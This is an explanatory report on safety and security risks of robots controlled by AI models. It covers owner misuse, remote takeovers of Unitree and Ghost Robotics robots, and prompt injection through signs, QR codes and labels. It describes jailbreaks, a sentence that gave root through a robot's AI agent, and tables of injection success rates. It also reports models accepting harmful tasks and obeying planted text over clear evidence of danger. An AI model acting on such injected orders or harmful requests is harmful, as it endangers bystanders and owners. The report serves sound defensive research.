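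Microsoft's CoPilot rated one harmful task acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, ten. All four accepted the task of taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. The models seem to have responded more to the name of an offence than to the act. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a task that described photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

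The study applies a very strict standard, classing a model as unsafe after a single failure. It also counts rating a harmful task "feasible" as a failure, which ChatGPT did 17 times. That is weaker evidence, because a model can correctly judge that a robot could steal a wallet without agreeing to carry out the theft. When the researchers asked the models to rate acceptability as well as difficulty, overall errors fell from about a fifth of answers to about an eighth, so some of the failures came from how they had asked the question.

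Each model in the study answered once per condition, and no robot moved. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), which announced the study's journal publication, called such robots "currently unsafe", but the chatbots tested dated from December 2023, almost two years earlier. In tests Downing described in 2026, newer models attempted plainly harmful tasks with real robot arms, which is more recent evidence that the problem persists.

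### Does an owner need a jailbreak?

The main objection to treating this as a new danger is that owners have easier ways to misuse a robot. Nearly every robot dog comes with a hand controller or an app. An owner who wants it to walk into someone can push the joystick forward, and the motors will respond regardless of the language model's output. Owners who can program can write the movements directly, and those who prefer to give spoken orders can connect a different model, including one with its safety training removed. If any of these methods does the same damage, getting past the built-in model's refusal doesn't enable the owner to do more harm.

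The RoboPAIR results support the objection. Robey and colleagues note that the Go2 can perform every harmful task on their list with combinations of its built-in functions. A person holding the controller can already make it walk a metre and sit, so the jailbreak adds nothing to what they can do for that task.

The Thermonator is a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, which Robey describes as a larger cousin of the Go2. It shoots flames up to about nine metres and sold for less than $10,000. Its owner steers it from the Go2's app, and can use it to set fire to something without having to jailbreak a model. The flamethrower makes it far more dangerous than a jailbroken Go2 without one.

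A language model played a larger part in another case. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a hobbyist who had connected its voice service to a motorised rifle mount, which aimed and fired in response to spoken commands. OpenAI could enforce its rules because the model ran on its servers. But the hobbyist still had the mount and could in principle have controlled it with another speech model or a keypad.

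Switching to another model is also getting easier. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and got it to paint a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five attempts. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, predicts that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot with an internet connection. If so, many models other than the one that comes with a robot will be able to control it.

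The objection is therefore very strong for a single violent act by an owner standing nearby. It is weaker when the alternatives require skills the owner lacks or the owner's constant attention.

### What an unskilled owner gains

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much Claude helps people who are not robotics experts work with a robot. It randomly divided eight Anthropic employees without that expertise into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball.

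The teams first steered the dog with the maker's controller. Anthropic included this stage only to familiarise people with the robot and expected no uplift in it. The teams then had to connect their own computers to the dog, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. In the last stage, they had to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

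The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was largest in connecting to the robot dog and its sensors. The other team found misleading advice online, gave up on the easiest method, and connected only after the organisers gave it a hint. But the other team was faster at writing the steering program and at tracking the dog's position.

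The experiment also nearly caused an accident. The team using Claude told its robot dog to move at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it reached them.

Each condition had one team, so a few unusually good or bad programmers could explain much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic thinks the gap would probably be smaller among people less familiar with AI.

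By the following year, the model could do the programming without the team. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat the programming tasks three times. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. The model took an average of under 10 minutes to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

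The model got the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to fetch it. People had done this by hand with some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and correct for it. So an owner who wants precise control of one nearby robot may still do better with a joystick than with a model.

Project Fetch partly answers the objection that an owner can simply program the robot. Most people can't, at least not quickly, and a model can now do it for them in minutes. But this help didn't depend on a jailbreak, because reading a camera and making a robot walk are ordinary requests that a model has no reason to refuse. An owner can get most of the program through such requests and add the harmful purpose at the end.

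A refusal matters more when the request has to reveal its purpose, as when an owner wants the robot to choose a victim. The jailbroken Jackal did something similar when it found people sitting at desks on its map of a laboratory and recommended the spot beside them for the bomb. When the researchers asked it to find weapons, it suggested how someone could hit people with desks and chairs. These suggestions would hardly help someone who could see the room, but they could help someone who was elsewhere.

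### How capable the models are at controlling robots

The uplift also depends on whether the robot can complete the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in the company's test with physical robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 79, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 75. Both tests measure what models can do alone, so they can't show uplift over teleoperation.

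Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already-trained controller. No current model can control a humanoid without such a controller, so an owner who switches to another model still needs the robot maker's walking software or an equivalent.

Robots are becoming more capable very quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best system's score on its index of robot skill rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. But Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If an owner tried to use such a robot as a weapon today, it would often fail, but that may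 soon change.

### One owner with several robots

A joystick normally occupies one person per robot. A robot that can work by itself for a while lets its owner attend to others in the meantime. If each robot needs *t*ₐ of attention and then works alone for *t*ₙ, one person can keep about

*N* = 1 + *t*ₙ / *t*ₐ

robots busy. With a joystick, *t*ₙ is close to zero and *N* is about 1. If giving an order takes 20 seconds and the robot then works for five minutes, *N* is 16. If it gets stuck every 40 seconds and needs another 20 seconds of help, *N* falls to 3. Reliability therefore matters as much as obedience, and the current failure rates would keep an owner busy.

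This is an advantage over teleoperation, but not always over an ordinary program. One operator can fly hundreds of drones in a light show because every drone follows a path planned in advance. A language model helps most when the robots have to do different things in unmapped places. That might matter to a company or an armed group, but few households own more than one or two robots.

### Working without a connection

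Teleoperation fails when the radio signal is too weak or jammed, but a robot with a model on board can continue. This could matter to an owner who wants to send a robot through a thick-walled building, or who doesn't want to stay within range.

But many robots that use language models depend on a connection even more than a joystick does. The Go2's voice mode sent each request to GPT-3.5 over the internet, so it would have stopped working in a cellar where the hand controller might still have worked. *Robot-Use Agents* also describes long delays between commands, partly because of slow internet connections and partly because the models take time to process requests.

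A model that runs on the robot needs no network connection, and if it is an open model, the owner can more easily retrain it or replace it with one that doesn't refuse harmful requests. A simple attack may need no language model at all, since even a robot vacuum can follow a stored route on a timer. Working offline makes AI-driven robots more useful to attackers, but it gives them little additional reason to jailbreak the model that came with the robot.

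### Blaming the robot

If a robot hits someone after its owner told it to clear the hallway, the owner can claim that it misunderstood. The claim would often be believable, because robots do misunderstand instructions. An owner who had used a joystick to steer the robot into the person would find it hard to call this an accident. After the kick in Xinjiang, nobody could establish whether a model or a person had been in control.

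This could make attacks built from ordinary steps attractive, since each instruction would look innocent to anyone who read it later. But a jailbreak can leave more evidence than a hand controller, which may record nothing. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may have a record of the owner's first request, the refusal and the film story that followed. None of these studies measured whether using a robot makes it easier to escape blame.

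### Harm that continues for months

Defeating a robot's refusal can give its owner something that manual control doesn't, and the strongest reason to think so is probably that the robot can then act without the owner's involvement. Someone controlling a robot by hand has to be there, or at least connected, every time, while a robot that accepts a standing order can carry it out every day while the owner is at work.

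A robot makes little difference to some kinds of harm. For example, a cheap hidden camera can photograph a shower room every 15 minutes and is much harder to notice than a robot. A robot makes more difference when the harm involves moving things around a home, because a timer and a simple program can't easily find a walking frame that is in a different place each day. A robot could recognise the frame and put it out of reach whenever the person who uses it sits down, which would otherwise require someone in the house. Over several months, this could confine the person to a chair or cause a fall that breaks a hip.

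The alternatives in the objection are also less convincing here. Steering the robot by hand over the internet would take up much of the owner's day. Programming it or installing another model may be possible on a research robot, but makers of home robots can prevent both by locking the software. An owner without technical skills would then depend on the built-in model. Its refusal could be the only thing preventing the misuse, because the robot would move too slowly and gently to trigger a speed or force limit.

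An owner who wants to use a robot to harm someone might not need a jailbreak. Taking away a mobility aid was the one harmful task that all four chatbots accepted in the study by Azeem and colleagues, who note that doing so repeatedly can be a hate crime in the UK. The request sounds like tidying up, so to refuse it, the model would need information about whose aid it is and whether that person agreed to have it moved. The robot could ask that person, provided that the owner can't order it not to.

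## Takeover by a remote attacker

A remote attacker is someone who reaches the robot over a network or by radio without permission. A model's refusal may be the only thing that stops an unskilled owner from misusing the robot, but it can't stop an attacker who controls the robot's computer.

### Reach and control

Some takeovers work only within radio range. Bluetooth usually covers a few tens of metres at most, so the attacker may be in the next flat or on the pavement outside. Other takeovers require access to the robot's local network, which could come from being a guest or from infecting a laptop on that network. An attacker who gets in over the internet can be in another country and may not know whose robot it is.

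The harm also depends on what the attacker gains.

| What the attacker gains | What they can do | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone | Watch the household and learn when nobody is home | The attacker can't move anything |
| Motion commands | Drive the robot as its operator would | Speed and force limits, and any obstacle stop that a command can't switch off |
| Full control of the computer | Change software limits, replace the AI model, block updates, alter the robot's records | The physical strength of the motors, and safety functions on separate hardware, such as a wired stop button |

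One flaw can give different attackers different amounts of control. *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, describes an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1. An outsider could use it without logging in to locate robots around the world and watch live video from any that were online. They could take full control only if the owner had never changed the default login details.

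### Flaws in Bluetooth setup

Owners often connect a new robot to their Wi-Fi by typing the password into a phone, which passes it to the robot over Bluetooth. Two of the best-documented attacks on Unitree's robots started from this setup step.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The robots protected their setup messages with fixed keys, which Makris had already found and published, and didn't properly check what the messages contained. As a result, anyone in Bluetooth range could run programs on the robot with root access, which gives unrestricted administrator rights. The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share the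 same built-in software according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws.

The program that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted the robot. Makris said an attacker could also, for example, hide software in the robot that sends out data and prevents the owner from installing updates. The flaw was also "wormable", meaning a hijacked robot could search for others nearby and take them over without anyone's help.

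The two researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer.

Olivier Laflamme published the second attack, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026, after about three months of work on the G1. The robot now gave out its setup key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. Laflamme combined this mistake with flaws in the phone app and the robot's software to gain root access to the computer that controls the G1's walking (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

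An attack that needs several flaws in a row fails if the maker repairs any one of them. In July, Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service, which stopped Laflamme's demonstrated attack without any change to the robots. But the other flaws remained, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the route was still open to someone who already had the robot's key or an account linked to it. That could include a former employee of the laboratory that owns the robot. Unitree released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly closes the route, but Laflamme had not checked it.

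Laflamme's title, quoted in full in Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), refers to "any" G1 within Bluetooth range. But the official record of the flaw, VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, lists only the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on just two machines in one room, so nobody knows how well the attack would spread in a busy warehouse.

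Unitree handled the second case much better than the first. It paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward for the two main flaws, and he described working with its security team as close to ideal.

### Getting in through the AI agent

In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao demonstrated a takeover of a robot through its AI. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, they showed that a single spoken or typed sentence to a Unitree humanoid's AI agent could give them root access.

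The agent turned spoken requests into actions. According to heise online's *39C3*, it used one of OpenAI's ChatGPT models, and the researchers worded a request that led it to run system commands with root access. This was a jailbreak, since they were giving the agent an instruction. The 2024 jailbreaks of the Go2 made the robot perform movements from its list of functions, but this one had a much larger effect because it gave the researchers control of the computer that runs such functions.

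The agent could do this only because the robot's software let it run commands with those rights, which a feature for making a robot wave or walk doesn't need. A model that refused more reliably would have made the attack harder, but removing the rights would have made the same sentence nearly harmless.

Speaking to a robot normally requires being near it. Qu and colleagues report that they got around this limit with a separate flaw in Unitree's cloud management service, which let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, including its camera and loudspeaker.

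The researchers also found that they could take control of a G1 through its hand controller's radio link, without using the internet or the AI. The link had no encryption and very weak checks on who was sending. In a recorded demonstration, they steered a G1 that they had never touched and whose pairing password they didn't have. Unitree told them it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so robots already sold will keep the flaw.

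The talk also covered a cheaper version of Unitree's G1 whose software blocks some movements. The researchers removed the block after two weeks' work on the protected control software. They then had a robot throw hard punches at a test dummy when it heard a code word. A limit that exists only in software can be removed by changing the software, so the missing movements are not a reliable safety feature, though a buyer might take them for one.

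### The Shanghai demonstrations

Members of the same team, from the security company Darknavy, had already shown in Shanghai that a hijacked humanoid could be made to attack someone nearby. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, reported on the demonstration for the Chinese business news service Yicai. About a minute after Qu began the attack, the light on a Unitree humanoid's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. Then, on Qu's command, it rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist.

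At GEEKCon, a hacking competition, Qu and Xu used spoken commands to take over a Unitree humanoid that was connected to the internet. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes how that robot then used short-range radio to take over a second one, which had no internet connection, in less than three minutes. A hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin on the stage and punched it to the ground. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes an Interesting Engineering article that describes the same sequence.

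Keeping a robot off the internet is useful but not enough, because a robot with a working radio can still be attacked by a machine beside it. The punch is weaker evidence about injuries, because the researchers chose a target that stood still in an open space, and a mannequin on a stage can't step aside or press a stop button. The demonstration does show that an intruder could make a robot walk up to a human-sized target and hit it, which restarting the robot would not have shown.

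### Locking out the operator

A takeover can also prevent the rightful operator from stopping the robot. The clearest evidence comes from the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the US company Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a critical flaw in how the robot communicated with its control tablet. The connection was unencrypted and had no way to confirm who was sending commands, so an attacker could imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot through Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network.

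In July 2026, INCIBE issued a second advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, which describes three flaws in a version of the control app. The first lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. The second lets an intruder join a session without the operator noticing. The third lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

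An operator who has lost the connection to a robot cannot stop it over the network. Someone near the robot would have to stop it by hand, which may be dangerous if it is moving fast. The calculation in the section on reaction time allowed one second for a supervisor to press stop. If the supervisor's button no longer works, the robot keeps going until something else stops it, so the delay has no upper limit.

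Both advisories stated that no solution had been reported. INCIBE did not record any of the flaws as having been exploited.

### How common such flaws are

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 flaws the group assessed, attackers could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. The database has 255 records specifically about robots.

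| Finding | Robot records | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs only a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| The group found confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The group thinks the physical effects could be serious | 81 | 31.8% |

The 81 records reflect the group's own judgement about what could happen, not a count of attacks or injuries. The three sets of records also overlap to an unknown extent, so it would be wrong to conclude that anyone on a network can exploit 81 dangerous flaws.

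The 128 records without a confirmed fix may include flaws that a maker repaired without anyone checking, as may have happened with UniBLEed. Still, the group found confirmed fixes for 90% of the flaws in AI software, so robots compare badly even if the count misses some repairs.

A database of published flaws also reflects where researchers have looked. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A maker with no entries may have secure robots, or robots that researchers haven't examined because they are too expensive. The group also has a commercial connection to VicOne, a security company that helped build the database. VicOne researchers organise the group's events, according to CTFtime, which lists hacking contests.

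The robots may have so many flaws partly because of who bought the first ones. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Yicai that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024. Many came with remote login and low-level control switched on, because developers find these convenient. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before selling a car.

### What the AI model contributes

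Most of these takeovers would have worked on a robot with no language model. The attacks on the Bluetooth setup, the hand controller and the Vision 60 exploited missing checks in ordinary software. Refusal training does not affect the second stage of the Darknavy attack. Xiao told Qiao that the hacker first gains control remotely, then bypasses the official controller to activate the motors directly.

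An intruder with root access can also change the model. Laflamme warns that someone who takes over a G1 could replace its onboard AI models, tamper with its movement software and disable collision detection. The intruder can replace a model that reliably refuses harmful requests with one that doesn't, provided the robot's computer can run the new model or connect to a server that runs it.

An attacker can still get in through the model, as in the Hamburg talk, but some attacks on AI features don't involve the model at all. One of Laflamme's two routes went through the G1's chatbot service, which accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it saved them. That flaw would have existed even if the model had refused every request. Adding a chatbot to a robot therefore brings in ordinary software bugs as well as the risk that someone will talk the model into doing something it shouldn't.

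After the takeover, the robot's model could do skilled work that the intruder can't do by remote control. Suppose the intruder steers a hijacked humanoid over the internet and sees its video 0.3 seconds late. When the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, it is already 45 cm ahead of its position in the video, which makes it hard to steer through a doorway, let alone use to pick up keys from a table. A planner on the robot works from current images, so the intruder can ask it to fetch the keys and leave the movements to the robot. The intruder might not need a jailbreak, because the request sounds innocent and appears to come from the owner's account.

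An intruder who has the owner's password but not root access can't replace the model, so its refusals still matter. The intruder may have to persuade it to do anything obviously harmful. This protection is weaker if the app also has a joystick that controls the robot directly.

An attacker can also use their own AI model to program the robot, as Claude did in Project Fetch. Models are also getting better at finding the flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude, given a body of code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs, along with many new ones. These were not robot bugs, but much of a robot's software is of the same general kind. Such help could remove obstacles like the two weeks that the Hamburg researchers spent on the G1's protected software, or Laflamme's three months. Makers can use the same models to find flaws first, but an owner benefits only if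 the maker releases a fix and the robot installs it.

### Is this ordinary cybersecurity?

These cases have ordinary cybersecurity causes. Fixed keys, missing logins and a cloud service that doesn't check ownership are old mistakes, and Paganini points out that one type of flaw in UniBLEed is decades older than humanoid robots. Researchers were also finding such problems in robots before AI drove them. IOActive (2026) says its researchers found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers in 2017 and successfully attacked industrial robots designed to work beside people. The remedies are also familiar: a separate key for each robot, a login for every command, and software that has only the rights it needs.

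The usual severity ratings work less well for robots because they can leave out physical danger to people. VulnCheck rates the Bluetooth route in UniBLEed 7.7 out of 10. The score reflects how hard the attack is and how badly it affects the device's secrecy, correct operation and availability. An office printer with an equally accessible flaw and equally complete loss of control would also score 7.7, although only the robot could walk into a child. The scoring system has optional ratings for danger to people, but the published score doesn't use them. A company that fixes flaws in order of score could therefore fix the printer before the robot.

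Takeovers also undermine a common calculation in safety engineering. Suppose a robot has a speed limit and an obstacle stop, and each fails to work on one in 1,000 occasions when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one occasion in a million. Accidents may come close to this if the two mechanisms really are separate. But if both run on the computer that the intruder controls, the intruder can switch both off at once. The chance that both fail is then the chance of a takeover, and making either mechanism more reliable doesn't reduce it.

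Security staff also have fewer good options once they discover the intrusion. They can usually disconnect a hacked office computer and examine it later. A hijacked robot may keep carrying out the intruder's stored instructions after staff disconnect it from the network. Cutting the power may make a humanoid fall on someone. Recorded Future recommends that companies prepare an emergency procedure for removing robots and work out what it would cost to run without them.

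Robot makers therefore need the usual security measures and, in case those fail, at least one safety function on separate hardware. On a robot arm, this could be a circuit that measures speed and applies the brakes. A humanoid's circuit would be much harder to build because it would also have to keep the robot balanced while lowering it to the ground.

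## Attacks through signs, objects and sounds near the robot

An environmental attack reaches the AI model through the robot's cameras and microphones, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the robot's software.

### How a description becomes an order

A household robot has to read to be useful. It needs the label to tell salt from sugar, and it should keep off a floor with a "wet paint" notice. When it reads the guest's card about throwing the cup away, it also learns that somebody has left a card with those words in the kitchen.

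A model can mistake this fact for an order because, as in a VLA, images and words enter the same calculation. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a vision-language model as

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*)).

Here *I* is the camera image and *p* is the text prompt, which includes the user's request. The functions *f*ᵥ and *f*ₜ convert the image and the prompt into the same kind of numerical representation, and the language model *f*ₗ combines them to produce the output *y*. The formula doesn't distinguish the owner's order from the words on the card, which are only part of the scene. Training can teach a model to treat them differently, but this learned tendency can fail. Some robots convert any writing in the image to plain text before passing it to the planner. This removes even the visual evidence that the words came from a card.

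Software agents have the same weakness. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), instructions hidden in a server's reply hijacked AI security-testing tools in all 14 variants of the attack.

Limited abilities partly protected early vision-language models. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, drew instructions onto images and found that GPT-4V switched to the attacker's task 15.8% of the time. The attack required a model that was good at both reading characters and following instructions. Developers want robots to have both abilities, so improving them can make this attack easier unless models also learn whose instructions to follow.

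### Obeyed text, misperception and deception

Something left near a robot can mislead it in three ways. Suppose there is a bottle of bleach beside the kettle.

| Type | What the attacker leaves | Would it mislead a careful person? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed text | A note telling robots to pour the bottle into the kettle | No, the person would find the note strange | Keeping text in the scene separate from orders |
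| Misperception | A printed pattern that makes the vision model classify the bleach as water | No, it looks like decoration | Better vision models, or a second kind of sensor |
| Deception | A water label on the bleach bottle | Yes | Checking the claim another way |

Strictly speaking, an attack is a prompt injection only if it uses text that the robot obeys. Misperception is an older problem, which researchers studied in driving software before language models controlled vehicles. Burbano and colleagues cite work in which dirty-looking patterns on a road misled a car's lane-keeping system. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists newer attacks of this kind on VLAs. One of them, Tex3D, changes the surface pattern of objects. Another, Phantom Menace, interferes with the signals that reach the robot's sensors, and its developers tested it in simulation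 and on a real robot.

Patterns can be harder to use than words. Burbano and colleagues tried one on a model choosing a roof for a drone to land on. A pattern covering 5.5% of the image, enough to hide most of the landing area, misled the model 10% of the time. Enlarging it to 64% of the image raised the success rate to 40%, but people would notice a pattern that size.

The line between obeying text and being deceived by it is less clear. The signs in the same study included an order to drive on, a police marking on a civilian car, and a notice that a dangerous roof was safe. Whether a false sign would also fool a person depends on what else that person can see. A person might well believe the police marking. But a pilot who could see people all over a roof wouldn't land there because of a notice, so a model that does is giving the text too much weight.

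### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to put the content in view of the robot's camera or play it within range of its microphone. They don't need an account, a network connection or ownership of the robot. They may not even need to visit. If a household robot carries parcels indoors, a stranger could mail a parcel with the content printed on its label.

A more reliable attack takes preparation. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can test signs on the same model beforehand and who knows the robot's task and standing instructions. They argue that product documents often disclose this information, or that it leaks. A guest with a handwritten card and no such preparation would probably succeed less often.

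The victim is often the robot's user. In the cup example, the owner's request was genuine, so checking who gave the order would not reveal the attack. If the robot keeps a record of spoken requests but not of what its camera saw, the owner may even be blamed for what the robot did.

### Signs for cars and drones

Burbano and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Santa Cruz, designed their signs by automatic search. The first stage adapted PAIR, with a language model suggesting short phrases and the software testing each one on a set of images. A second search then chose the phrase and its colours together by trying many combinations and concentrating on the kinds that worked. In mathematical terms, the search looks for the design π that maximises

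Σᵢ 𝟙[*f*(*p*, *g*(*I*ᵢ, π)) = *y*ᵢ],

where *g* adds the sign to image *I*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for that image, and 𝟙 counts 1 for each success. The sum runs over many images because an attacker can't know exactly where the robot will be when it takes its picture.

The table shows how often two models gave the attacker's chosen answer, first without a sign and then with one. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

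| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a crowded roof over an empty one (simulated images) | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| Drone mistakes a civilian car for a police car (simulated images) | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
| Car takes an unsafe action (real street photographs, sign added digitally) | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
| Robot car drives at an obstacle, printed sign on the obstacle | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
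| Robot car drives at an obstacle, printed sign beside it | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

InternVL was often wrong even without a sign, so the attack accounts for only some of its errors. In the street photographs, the attack added about 18 percentage points to its error rate. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs in new scenes because it reads text better. This explanation fits the earlier finding by Kimura and colleagues.

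For the last two rows, the researchers put a small robot car in a university corridor with a second car blocking its way. They printed the signs and photographed the scene from the first car's position, varying the light and the positions of the second car and the sign. The percentages measure the model's decisions on those photographs, not collisions, and no people were present.

In one written explanation, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign's order to go ahead as a reason to believe it was safe. The model had the information it needed to stop, so better visual perception wouldn't have helped.

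The researchers also ran a drone through complete simulated flights in which it had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When a sign labeled the debris-covered roof as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of flights, even though its height, its angle and the light kept changing.

A sign's wording mattered most, but its colours mattered too. On one street photograph, two plain signs telling the car to go didn't stop GPT-4o from braking for pedestrians, but one of them worked after the researchers changed only its colours. For the drone landing, a poorly chosen phrase in the best colours succeeded 6% of the time, good phrases in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, and the best phrase and colours together succeeded 73% of the time. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack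 AI-enabled robots*, Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the research, says the team is still trying to understand why the models respond as they do.

### A simulated robot that reads labels

The models also differ in which wordings they follow. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot running ROS 2, a widely used open-source robot software platform. The robot's planner received the text of a label on an object and had to choose between driving to zone A and zone B. An ordinary label sent it to A. The attack labels began the same way but added an order to go to B, written in one of three styles. Each model had 100 runs per style.

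| Model | Openly cancels earlier orders | Imitates a system message | Imitates chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest model, Gemma, was as vulnerable as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Two models always resisted attacks that openly tried to cancel earlier orders but never resisted the other styles of attack. Dorzhiev suspects their safety training focused on the wording typical of such open attempts, though the study didn't test this.

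Dorzhiev set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so most of the 100 runs repeat a single test, and a rate of 100% means only that one label worked reliably. The repetition did help with DeepSeek. The third label had worked every time in five runs, but over 100 runs its rate was 61%. Another 15% of those runs timed out because the model's server was slow, and Dorzhiev counted them as failures. Among the runs that finished, the rate was about 72%.

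A more basic limitation is that the robot took its orders from the label even in the ordinary runs. An attacker could presumably have replaced the label with a plain order to go to zone B, and the robot would have had no reason to refuse. The experiment therefore measures which of two conflicting orders on a label a model follows, not whether a label can override a user's request, which is the greater worry in a home.

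Dorzhiev tried three other routes into the model:

- **Images.** Text-recognition software read five computer-generated pictures of labels, one of them blurred, accurately enough to preserve the orders. No camera was involved.
- **Sound.** A computer voice spoke the attack labels, and speech-recognition software transcribed each recording once. DeepSeek then obeyed the transcripts in 97% to 100% of 30 runs each. The transcription had garbled one of them badly, but the order to go to zone B survived.
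- **Lidar.** False distance readings made the robot turn or stop in all 90 runs. In one version it stopped although the readings showed a clear path ahead.

The lidar attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, so it isn't really an environmental attack. Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with this access could send commands to the wheels instead. False readings are harder to detect, though, because the records show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles.

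Dorzhiev also built a filter that checks text before it reaches the planner. It stopped all the original attack labels and let through 20 ordinary commands. Against 19 disguised versions of the attack, it failed in 58 of 570 trials (about 10%), and two of the versions caused all the failures. Much of its success came from blocking any message that named both zones. That rule works for a robot that has two destinations and takes one-step orders, but it would also block a genuine request to carry a box from zone A to zone B.

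### Sounds and QR codes near a real robot dog

In August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated environmental attacks on a Unitree Go2 robot dog at the Black Hat USA security conference, under the name "Kinetic Prompt Injection". Antipov (2026) describes the demonstration in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab. BT6 used the robot with two versions of Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. The attacks used the robot's standard camera and microphone and didn't require stolen passwords or changes to its built-in software.

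In one test, people spoke near the robot, and the model treated their words as part of its situation, which could lead it to choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech. In another test, the robot's camera read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably. For an attacker, a QR code has an advantage over a written sign because bystanders can't read it without a phone.

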